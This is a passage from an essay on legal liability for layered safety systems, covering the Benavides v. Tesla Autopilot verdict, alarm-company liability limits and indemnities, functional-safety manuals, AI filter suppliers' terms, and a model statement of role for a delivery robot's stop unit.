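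In *D'Amario v. Ford* (2001), the Florida Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could not reduce its liability for the added injury by blaming the driver who caused the collision. This resembles the Barcelona appeal court's view that a last barrier exists because other people make mistakes. The Florida legislature reversed the *D'Amario* rule in 2011, and juries must now consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident.

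### Taking on somebody's protection

Product liability often doesn't cover remote monitoring, inspection and maintenance because they are services, but section 324A of the Restatement (Second) may. It applies to a firm that undertakes services for someone else and should recognise that they are necessary to protect a third person. If the firm is careless, it is liable for the third person's physical injury if its carelessness increased the risk, if it had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victim, or if the harm happened because the other party or the victim relied on the firm.

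In *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), a truck killed a 14-year-old boy who was walking to his school bus in the dark, near a street light that wasn't working. The co-operative had a contract to maintain the light. Florida's Supreme Court held that the co-operative owed the boy a duty of care, although he was not a party to the contract.

A robot maker that sells remote monitoring to a delivery company is in a similar position. If it describes the service as the final safeguard and the delivery company therefore employs no supervisors of its own, an injured pedestrian can argue that the harm resulted from the delivery company's reliance on the service, even if the pedestrian had never heard of it. If the maker calls the service an extra layer, it has a better defence, because several courts say that a firm takes over another's duty only when it replaces the other's safety work,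 not when it adds to it. That description won't help much if the maker knows that the delivery company has stopped watching the robots.

### Who pays when three layers fail

Once a court has found several parties liable, state law determines how much the victim can collect from each. Suppose the delivery robot injures a pedestrian whose damages total $1 million: $400,000 for medical costs and lost earnings, and $600,000 for pain and suffering. The supplier's stop unit didn't detect the pedestrian, the builder's bumper didn't switch off the motors, and the delivery company's supervisor ignored an alarm. The jury assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the supplier, 60 per cent to the builder and 30 per cent to the delivery company, which is bankrupt and uninsured.

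| State | Rule | Most the supplier can owe | Most the builder can owe | Pedestrian collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Florida | Each pays its own share | $100,000 | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| New Jersey | Joint liability only for a party with at least 60% of the fault | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| California | Joint for financial losses, shares for pain and suffering | $460,000 | $760,000 | $820,000 |

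In Massachusetts, a supplier with a tenth of the blame could have to pay all the damages and then try to recover the rest from the builder. In Florida, the pedestrian bears the bankrupt company's $300,000 share. California makes an exception for companies that supplied the same defective product, which remain jointly liable even for pain and suffering. This would raise the most that each firm could have to pay. The pedestrian would still collect $820,000, because the exception doesn't cover the delivery company, which only bought the robot.

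If the supplier had advertised its unit as the final safeguard, the jury might have given it 40 per cent of the fault and the builder 30. In Florida, the supplier's bill would then rise from $100,000 to $400,000. In New Jersey, nobody would reach 60 per cent any longer, so the pedestrian would collect only $700,000. Under a threshold like New Jersey's, victims can recover less when fault is spread evenly over many layers.

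A worker injured in a factory usually can't sue the employer, whose insurance pays limited compensation regardless of fault, so the worker sues the suppliers of the machine and its safety devices. In some states the jury may still assign the employer a share of the fault, and the worker then can't collect that share of the damages from anyone.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* tests several of these rules on a car whose driver was supposed to be the final safeguard, because Tesla's Autopilot needed constant supervision. Most of the undisputed facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

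On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot was limited to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly injured.

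McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which was 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. That was roughly the distance it would need to stop on a dry road if the driver reacted instantly.

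Tesla had a layer meant to keep drivers attentive. The car sounded a chime if it didn't detect hands on the wheel, and it disabled Autopilot after enough warnings. Tesla owners called this a "strikeout". But a driver could restore Autopilot by stopping and shifting into park, then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on that trip, and he was one chime away from another.

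### The families' case and Tesla's

The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, said that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it wasn't designed for, it didn't monitor their attention properly, and it didn't brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also said that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately and had encouraged them to trust the system too much.

Tesla's descriptions of Autopilot's role varied. The owner's manual limited it to motorways and similar roads, and told drivers never to rely on automatic braking to avoid a collision. A Tesla video said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, chief executive Elon Musk predicted that by the following year, at the latest, human intervention would make the cars less safe. McGee's view was somewhere in between. He knew that the car wasn't self-driving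 and that he was responsible for stop signs, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that he was speeding in the dark, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped for him. Tesla also argued that every driver knows to watch the road and that it had repeatedly told McGee to do so.

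Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the plaintiffs' claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because nobody had shown that McGee's car differed from its intended design. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires the victim to have relied on the false statement, and the two people beside the Tahoe had never relied on anything Tesla said. The plaintiffs argued that McGee's reliance should be enough, as it is in some other states, but the judge held that Florida case law ruled this out.

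She let the claims about design and warnings go to the jury, and her reasons on warnings apply to many safety components:

- The danger that mattered was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, not driving without looking. Given the system's name and Tesla's public statements, a reasonable person might not find that danger obvious.
- The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so they were closer to instructions than to warnings.
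- The manual did mention injury and death, but McGee hadn't read it. In Florida this usually defeats a claim about a warning's wording. The plaintiffs could still argue that Tesla had made the manual too hard to find, since it existed only on the car's touchscreen.

Tesla's marketing therefore remained relevant after the misrepresentation claim was no longer part of the case, because it affected what an ordinary driver would expect, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove that McGee had heard Musk speak.

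### How strong was the evidence?

Tesla's argument about other cars in 2019 is strongest against the braking theory. The plaintiffs' own experts couldn't say for certain that the emergency braking was defective, and Tesla said it had designed the system only for vehicles ahead in the same lane. The argument is much weaker against the road theory, because Cadillac's Super Cruise already didn't work outside the roads it was designed for.

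The plaintiffs had the most difficulty with causation. Blocking Autopilot on Card Sound Road would not have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone. Mary Cummings, one of their experts, conceded that she could only speculate about whether he would have handled the phone in a car without Autopilot. She also had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers, although the insurance institute's telephone survey, described earlier, had found that it gave many people the wrong impression.

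The strikeouts, a later software change that suspended drivers who ignored warnings, are better evidence. Cummings thought they would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day. He might still have looked down, but a driver who doesn't believe Autopilot is watching the road has more reason to leave a phone on the floor for 11 seconds. The judge decided that this was enough to send the question to a jury, since a defect doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one.

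### The verdict

In August 2025, the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla owed $42.57 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), this was about $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

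Florida law allowed the jury to assign fault to McGee even though he had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. His share was about $86 million, which the plaintiffs can't collect from Tesla. In Massachusetts, or under the EU directive, Tesla could have been liable for the full $129 million, minus at most a credit for the settlement.

The result also depended on who was hurt. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. If McGee had sued Tesla over his own injuries and a jury had divided the fault the same way, he would have received nothing in most states, which deny compensation to anyone who bears most of the blame.

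### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and its supporters filed briefs in July 2026. The fullest published argument is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The brief argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding a safety feature. It says nobody claims that every car must have camera monitoring and a block on unsuitable roads, so Tesla could have reduced its risk of liability by leaving Autopilot out. It also warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for things that aren't a danger, and the driver behind may run into it.

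The plaintiffs argue that Autopilot made McGee less attentive, and a car without it would not have had that effect. The brief's argument about incentives would be strong if Autopilot had merely failed to help. But it isn't odd for a company to owe more once it has given people a reason to rely on it. The co-operative in the street light case would have owed the boy nothing if it had never agreed to maintain the light. The brief's argument is more persuasive for a safeguard such as ordinary emergency braking, which drivers rarely notice and don't seem to rely on.

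The plaintiffs replied in September 2026 that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla makes a potentially important procedural argument that if even one of the theories put to the jury lacked sufficient evidence, the court must order a new trial, because nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted. The braking theory is the most likely to lack sufficient evidence.

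The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misusing it. Federal courts that apply Florida law normally follow such decisions. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury blamed the driver more.

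Even if punitive damages are allowed, Florida generally limits them to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom applied this to the whole $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million. Tesla and the Chamber apply it to Tesla's own $42.57 million share, which gives $127.7 million and would reduce the total judgment from about $243 million to $170 million. Under the judge's reading, a company with 1 per cent of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and could owe $3 million in punitive damages, a strange result that the Chamber's reading avoids. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked for the lower limit if the court upholds the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla argues that the US Constitution requires a further cut, to no more than its share of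 the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

Tesla's latest reported filing dates from November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

### Autopilot in California

Courts in California have been more willing to hear claims about what Tesla said. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a family's pickup truck and killed 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado. Like the couple in Key Largo, he had not relied on Tesla's advertising. A state judge ruled in March 2025 that a jury could decide whether the Tesla's driver had relied on false claims about the system, according to the law firm Singleton's *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*. In another Autopilot case, *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California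 also let misrepresentation claims go ahead, because the plaintiffs had alleged misleading statements and reliance on at least one of them. A supplier that exaggerates its safeguard therefore takes a larger risk in California than in Florida, although neither ruling found that Tesla had misled anyone.

A regulator can bring a case without a victim. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising for using the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and for claiming that the car could make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the department accepted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot to market its cars in California and avoided the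 halt to sales, according to a February 2026 headline in Claims Journal.

The department's action changed the name, which none of the lawsuits had done in the more than six years since the Key Largo crash. It doesn't compensate people who have been hurt or settle whether the name caused any particular crash.

### New statutes

No federal statute enacted in 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced these rules. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings.

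California has made a narrower change. Since January 2026, a law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The builder of the delivery robot therefore could not use the defence that its learned planner had made its own decision. But the law allows other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the builder could still tell the jury that the supplier's stop unit or the supervisor should have prevented the accident.

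Florida considered moving in the opposite direction with Senate Bill 1616, which would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. The bill stalled in committee in March 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), though its sponsor can introduce it again.

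## Can a supplier limit its liability by calling its product one layer?

A supplier can often use a contract clause to limit what it owes its own customer to a few hundred dollars, but describing its product as one layer does not set such a limit. Neither the clause nor the description binds people who did not sign the contract, such as a pedestrian. The description is still useful if it tells the builder of a machine which other layers to provide.

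Burglar and fire alarm companies have long used such clauses. In a typical contract, the company states that it is not an insurer, that its fee is based on the value of the service, not the customer's property, and that it owes at most a small fixed sum if the alarm fails. In effect, the company sells one layer and leaves the customer to buy property insurance as another.

### A limit of $55.50

Holmes Protection monitored the fire alarms in a 42-storey Manhattan building. It stopped passing on signals one Saturday because of building work and resumed that night, but the building's chief engineer didn't know it had resumed. On the following Monday morning, in April 1985, the engineer phoned Holmes and asked the dispatcher to "activate" the system. The dispatcher thought this meant the system was to be out of service and ignored the fire signals that began to arrive seven to nine minutes later.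 Other people eventually reported the fire, and the building's owner claimed more than $7 million.

The contract excused Holmes from liability for negligence. A second clause limited any payment to the lesser of $250 or a tenth of the annual fee, which came to $55.50. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), Judge Kaye of New York's highest court held that both clauses protected Holmes against a claim of ordinary negligence but not against one of gross negligence, which means reckless indifference to other people's rights. A jury would have to decide whether the dispatcher had made a simple mistake or had recklessly failed to check.

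The court noted that such limits help keep alarms affordable, and the figures in the case support this. The fee works out at $555 a year. If the chance that a mistake by Holmes would let a small fire do $7 million of damage was 1 in 10,000 each year (an invented figure), the expected loss was $700 a year, more than the fee. The owner knew what the building was worth and could insure it.

Most American courts take a similar view. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon cites a survey with cases from more than 25 jurisdictions that upheld these limits, though the limits usually fail against claims of gross negligence.

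Proving gross negligence is hard. Hinshaw's *Federal Court Enforces Exculpatory Clause in Residential Alarm Contract* describes a Minnesota case in which an employee mishandled a low-temperature alarm from a customer's home. The court thought the employee might have been negligent but not reckless, so the exculpatory clause held. In a Georgia case, thieves disabled a jewellery shop's alarm by cutting its communication lines, and the shop's insurer paid out more than $1.2 million. The insurer alleged that the system should have had a cellular backup and a way to detect a cut line. According to White and Williams' *Beware a Security Company's Contract May Eliminate Your Causes of Action*, the court found that this didn't amount to a claim of gross negligence and upheld a $199 limit on liability. It dismissed the complaint but let the insurer try again.

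Strong advertising claims don't necessarily defeat the limit either. The trade magazine SDM reports on another jeweller, who had no insurance for the stolen stock and complained that the alarm company had called its system "state-of-the-art". The trial court still enforced the limit.

A supplier can lose the protection of a liability limit by hiding the clause. In *Monitronics International, Inc. v. Velma Veasley*, Judge Dillard (2013) refused to apply a $250 limit after an intruder attacked a customer in her home in Georgia. Motion sensors had triggered the alarm five times that day while she was at work. When she came home and the alarm sounded again, a Monitronics representative told her that a door probably lacked a delay timer, but didn't mention the earlier alarms. The intruder was still in the house. A jury found Monitronics negligent, though not grossly so, and the customer received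 $8.64 million.

The limit was in small print on the back of the contract, near the end of a long passage that also dealt with the police and fire departments. Georgia law requires such a clause to be explicit and prominent. The law firm Sutherland (2013) reported that the state's supreme court declined to review the decision. The case also shows that a supplier's duties can grow after the sale. The jury considered only what Monitronics did on the telephone that evening, when it reassured a customer who would otherwise have left the house.

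### People who did not sign

The Manhattan fire also led to claims among the companies involved. The owner had sued Holmes and the designers, makers and installers of the alarm equipment. Kaye held that these other companies could make Holmes pay its share of the owner's damages even if Holmes had been only ordinarily negligent, because they had never agreed to the clause. The owner had agreed to it, so if tenants won damages from the owner, the owner could make Holmes contribute only by proving gross negligence.

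The tenants had no claim against Holmes, because under New York law it owed them no duty. Illinois courts, however, let tenants in a neighbouring part of a burnt warehouse sue the alarm company, and the clause its customer had signed did not limit their claims.

Suppose the supplier of the delivery robot's stop unit has a similar clause in its contract with the builder, and the unit fails and the robot injures a pedestrian. In a state that follows Kaye's reasoning, a delivery company that pays the damages could recover the supplier's full share, because the company never agreed to the clause. The builder could recover only up to the clause's limit unless it proved gross negligence.

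### Writing down the assumptions

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains how engineers deal with a supplier that can't see the finished machine. Under IEC 61508, the supplier knows how its part fails, and the integrator knows the rest of the safety function, the conditions in which the machine will work, and who will be there to test and maintain it.

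Neither can assess the risk alone, because whether a fault is dangerous depends on how the product is used. The standard therefore requires a supplier that claims compliance to provide a safety manual that states its design assumptions and gives evidence for its claims.

Buyers often look for a certificate instead, although the standard doesn't require one. The 61508 Association warns that the figures on a certificate may describe only the best case, and that a product with a certificate but no manual doesn't comply. Its checklist for manuals has 22 items, including time limits, failure modes, common causes, conditions of use, tests and how to report failures. The Association also says that nobody can predict equipment failure rates to better than a factor of about ten, so a figure with three decimal places is misleading.

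Car makers call the same idea a "safety element out of context", meaning a part that a supplier develops under ISO 26262 without knowing which car it will go into. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022), a study of software that isolates programs running on the same computer, quotes the condition for using such a part: someone must be able to establish during integration that its assumptions are valid. If they don't fit the car, someone has to do an impact analysis.

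That covers faults, but a learned detector can miss a pedestrian even when nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such weaknesses. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to a component that plans a car's path. The supplier documents the situations that make the planner perform badly and the assumptions about how often this may happen. The car maker then checks whether those assumptions hold in the whole vehicle. For the stop unit, the supplier's list of situations would include black trousers and a muddy window.

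Such documents can also specify who provides the other layers. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Manual*, a template for open-source vehicle software, assumes that the operating system underneath is already qualified and that the integrator handles hardware failures. But the OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* requirements for devices that exchange safety messages leave the response to one kind of timing error to the vendor, the integrator "or both". Each firm could easily leave it to the other, so the manual for a particular device should specify which one is responsible.

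A manual won't list an assumption that nobody thought of. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests having both firms argue explicitly that their assumptions are complete. An assessor can then check whether the manufacturer has considered how people will use the product, and whether the supplier has considered how the manufacturer will build the part into it. Regulators may want to see these arguments. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance*, inspectors of hazardous sites look for evidence that the operator has allocated safety functions to appropriate layers. The guidance singles out sites that rely on a single safety system.

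In a lawsuit, these papers help whichever firm did what they required. Suppose the stop unit's manual specifies a clear view, and the builder confirmed in writing that it would keep the view clear, then added a rail that blocked it. The supplier has a good defence, much as Cameron had with its advice on batteries. A general sentence such as "the integrator must provide adequate additional protection" would help much less, because it doesn't specify a layer.

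The manual can also count against the supplier. If the supplier's own service reports show that most builders fit the unit as the only protection, it knows that its assumption about other layers is false. A court might regard continued silence as reckless, and the supplier could then lose its liability limit as well.

### What AI filter and robot suppliers tell their customers

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells filters that check an AI model's inputs and outputs. It describes the protection differently on its marketing page (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*), in its AI usage policy (2025), and in its customer agreement (2026).

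| Subject | Marketing page | AI policy | Customer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content and delivers "provably truthful responses" | AI output is probabilistic and may be inaccurate | AWS provides its services "as is" and doesn't promise that they are free of errors |
| Other layers | The filters are "an additional layer of safeguards" | For decisions that affect health, safety or basic rights, customers must add human oversight, testing and other safeguards | Customers must protect and back up their own data |
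| Failures | The filters "help" to prevent harmful content | Customers are responsible for actions and for failures to act | AWS owes at most 12 months' fees for the service concerned |

Strictly speaking, these statements are compatible. "Up to 88%" sets no minimum. The "provably truthful" answers are consistent with rules that AWS's software derives from a document the customer uploads, so an error in the document or the rules could let a false answer through. But someone who reads only the marketing page will probably expect more than someone who reads the agreement, and between AWS and the customer, the agreement replaces AWS's earlier statements.

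A filter that blocks at most 88 per cent of harmful content lets at least 12 per cent through. As a probability of failure on demand, 12 per cent would just miss the lowest safety integrity level, so a customer would be right to treat the filter as an extra layer. AWS's advice to engineers is consistent with this. Its *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* describes security as a responsibility shared by AWS and the customer, and on its security blog AWS tells developers to assess the risks thoroughly and build in safeguards from the beginning.

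Two smaller suppliers are more direct about failure. SafePrompt sells protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI model in text that the model will read. Its *Terms of Service* limit its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater, even if an injection gets through. SovereignShield warns that its filter may not catch every attack, especially when it runs on fixed rules only, and refuses liability for indirect losses even if an attack passes through the filter.

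Customers who read these terms of service learn plainly that the product can fail at its main job. But the engineer who connects the filter may never read them, so the technical documentation should also state any technical limit.

Suppliers of robot and machine parts put more of this information in the documents engineers will read. Omron says that its safety components reach their full potential only in a properly designed safety system, and that customers must test the components before the machine goes into service. Universal Robots' *Validity and Responsibility*, part of the instructions for an AI add-on to its robots, makes the integrator responsible for assessing the risks of the complete system, adding any safeguards the assessment requires and validating the result. Microchip's *System Integrator Responsibilities* similarly gives chip buyers recommended settings and assumptions of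 use.

These instructions give integrators a method for finding the missing layers but don't list the ones they will need. A company that sells the same part for many kinds of machine can hardly do more. But the supplier of a stop unit for pavement robots knows roughly what the machine will do, so it can be much more specific.

### Indemnities and insurance

In September 2015, Debbie Ann Crump used the emergency alarm in her apartment in Watertown, New York, because she was bleeding. Nobody came, and she died. The company that had installed the alarm had subcontracted the monitoring to Rapid Response and promised to indemnify it, meaning to cover what Rapid Response might have to pay. The New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, enforced the promise in *Marolf v Rapid Response Monitoring Services Incorporated* (2018), and said it would do so even if Rapid Response had been grossly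 negligent. In New York, only intentional harm makes such an indemnity invalid, because it changes who pays but leaves the injured party's right to compensation intact.

An indemnity can therefore protect a supplier where a limit can't. If a defective stop unit is entirely to blame for the earlier pedestrian's €40,000 loss, the pedestrian can claim all of it from either firm, and the contract determines only who bears the loss afterwards.

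| Contract between supplier and builder | Supplier bears | Builder bears |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | €40,000 | Nothing |
| Supplier owes the builder at most €2,000, and the pedestrian claims from the builder | €2,000 | €38,000 |
| Same limit, but the pedestrian claims from the supplier | €40,000 | Nothing |
| Builder indemnifies the supplier | Nothing | €40,000 |
| Builder indemnifies the supplier but is insolvent | €40,000 | Nothing |

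The limit therefore protects a supplier only if the pedestrian sues somebody else. The indemnity depends on the builder staying solvent and on careful drafting. Illinois courts, for example, require explicit wording before they let a firm pass on the cost of its own negligence.

The AWS agreement uses both devices. It limits each side's liability to 12 months' fees, but the limit does not apply to indemnities. The customer indemnifies AWS, as far as the law allows, against third-party claims over the customer's use of the services. AWS indemnifies the customer only against intellectual property claims. If a customer's AI agent harms someone who then sues AWS, the customer may owe far more than a year's fees.

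An insurer that has paid its customer can normally take over the customer's claim against whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. Many alarm contracts make the customer waive this right on the insurer's behalf, so the loss stays with the insurer. According to Barclay Damon's *Abacus Highlights Significance Of Waiver Of Subrogation Clauses* (2012), a waiver can protect a company in New York even from a claim of gross negligence, while an ordinary limit on liability can't. The Georgia court in the jewellery case said that neither kind of clause would protect a grossly negligent company in that state.

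The pedestrian agreed to no limit, indemnity or waiver, so none of these reduces their claim. In the EU, the product liability directive also forbids contracts from excluding liability to victims. But insurance can help the pedestrian, because a small supplier that owes €40,000 may not be able to pay it. A builder that wants to be sure of recovering its losses should ask for proof of the supplier's insurance as well as a promise.

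### Who ends up with the risk

The best argument for modest wording is that the supplier often can't know what other safeguards are in place, while the integrator can. A specific warning gives the integrator a reason to add a rear sensor or keep the speed down. Limits on liability can also keep cheap extra layers on the market. If the maker of a €300 sensor were liable to its customers for every loss on every machine, it might charge much more or stop selling to small firms.

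But the loss may then fall on someone who can't afford it. The Manhattan owner could insure a skyscraper, but the jeweller in SDM's report had no insurance for the stolen stock. The limit also weakens the supplier's reason to take care, because a company that owes $55.50 for a missed fire saves almost nothing by training its dispatchers better. Regulation can make up for some of this. New York City, for instance, could penalise alarm companies that failed to pass on signals or employ qualified operators.

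Calling a product one layer can also be misleading when the customer has no other. Suppose a small firm connects an AI agent to its bank account and buys a filter to block malicious instructions. The supplier calls the filter an additional layer, and designed it as one. But nothing else in the firm's system would stop a hidden instruction from moving the money, so the filter is actually the final safeguard.

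Whether it is fair to describe a product as only one layer depends largely on whether the customer can act on that description. A robot builder with safety engineers can add another layer, but the small firm may not know what a second layer would look like, and people often don't remember general disclaimers when they need them. At set-up, the supplier could ask which other control protects payments, and block payments above €500 until the customer names one. That would help the customer more than another paragraph of terms, and it would give the supplier a record of the customer's answer.

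### A statement of role for the stop unit

The supplier of the delivery robot's stop unit could put the following statement in its safety manual. The statement uses the figures from earlier sections, and "you" means the builder.

| Subject | Statement for the integrator |
|---|---|
| What the unit prevents | The robot driving forwards into an upright, stationary person or object at up to 1.8 metres per second on dry, level ground. The unit cuts the drive and brakes when it detects something within one metre in front. |
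| How often it fails | On about 1 demand in 100 under these conditions. The figure is uncertain, so plan for 1 in 30. |
| What it does not prevent | Collisions in reverse, falls from kerbs, or contact with anything lower than 20 centimetres. It may react too late to people running towards the robot, and it may miss very dark clothing or clear glass. It can't stop the robot if the brakes fail. |
| Layers you must provide | A planner that slows down for people without relying on this unit. Separate protection for reversing, kerbs and low objects. A bumper that switches off the motors. A sensor that stops the robot if the scanner's window is dirty. A speed limit of 1.2 metres per second on ice, or lower if the brakes grip less than a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. A remote supervisor who can stop the robot. |
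| When it is the final safeguard | When the person ahead is frail enough for a touch from the bumper to cause a fall. If 1 failure in 30 is too many for your streets, add a second sensor of another type and a second means of braking. |
| Priority | Any command to stop overrides any command to move. Neither the planner nor the supervisor can drive the robot while something is in the zone. |
| Daily test | Drive at full speed towards a dark, upright post, twice. The robot must stop both times without touching it. Then cover the scanner's window. The robot must refuse to move until you uncover it. |
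| Test before first use and after changes to brakes, mounting or speed | Make 300 runs with targets of different colours, heights and positions. If the unit misses any, don't rely on the figure of 1 in 100. |
| Records | Confirm in writing that each required layer exists. Report every missed stop to us. |

The second run in the daily test checks that the first left the unit working, which the test at Buncefield failed to do. The supplier also admits in the statement that the unit is sometimes the final safeguard, so the builder can't mistake "one layer" for a promise that another layer will always catch the failure.

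The builder should write the supervisor's version, because only the builder knows how the remote operation works. This version leaves out failure rates and focuses on what the supervisor has to do. When a robot at full speed is eight metres from a pedestrian, the supervisor has just over four seconds to start braking. That is enough time only if the supervisor is looking at that robot, so the builder also has to limit how many robots each supervisor watches.

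> The stop unit brakes for upright people and objects within one metre of the front of the robot, but it sometimes misses them, especially people in very dark clothes. It does not detect kerbs, anything behind the robot, or anything lower than 20 centimetres, such as the hand of someone who has fallen. Other sensors cover these dangers, but if you see one, stop the robot yourself. Watch whether the robot slows down for people. If it is eight metres from someone and still at full speed, press stop without waiting for the stop unit. We do not expect you to prevent a collision with someone who steps out less than five metres ahead. A stop always overrides a command to move, so the planner cannot overrule your stop button and you cannot overrule the stop unit. If the robot stops in the road and you cannot move it, ring the street team immediately. Your stop button and the stop unit use the same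 brakes, so if the robot slides or stops late, take it out of service. Before the first trip, watch the robot stop twice for the test post and refuse to move with its scanner covered. If it fails either test, do not send it out. We will also stage faults during some shifts to check that you have the time and the view you need to stop the robot.
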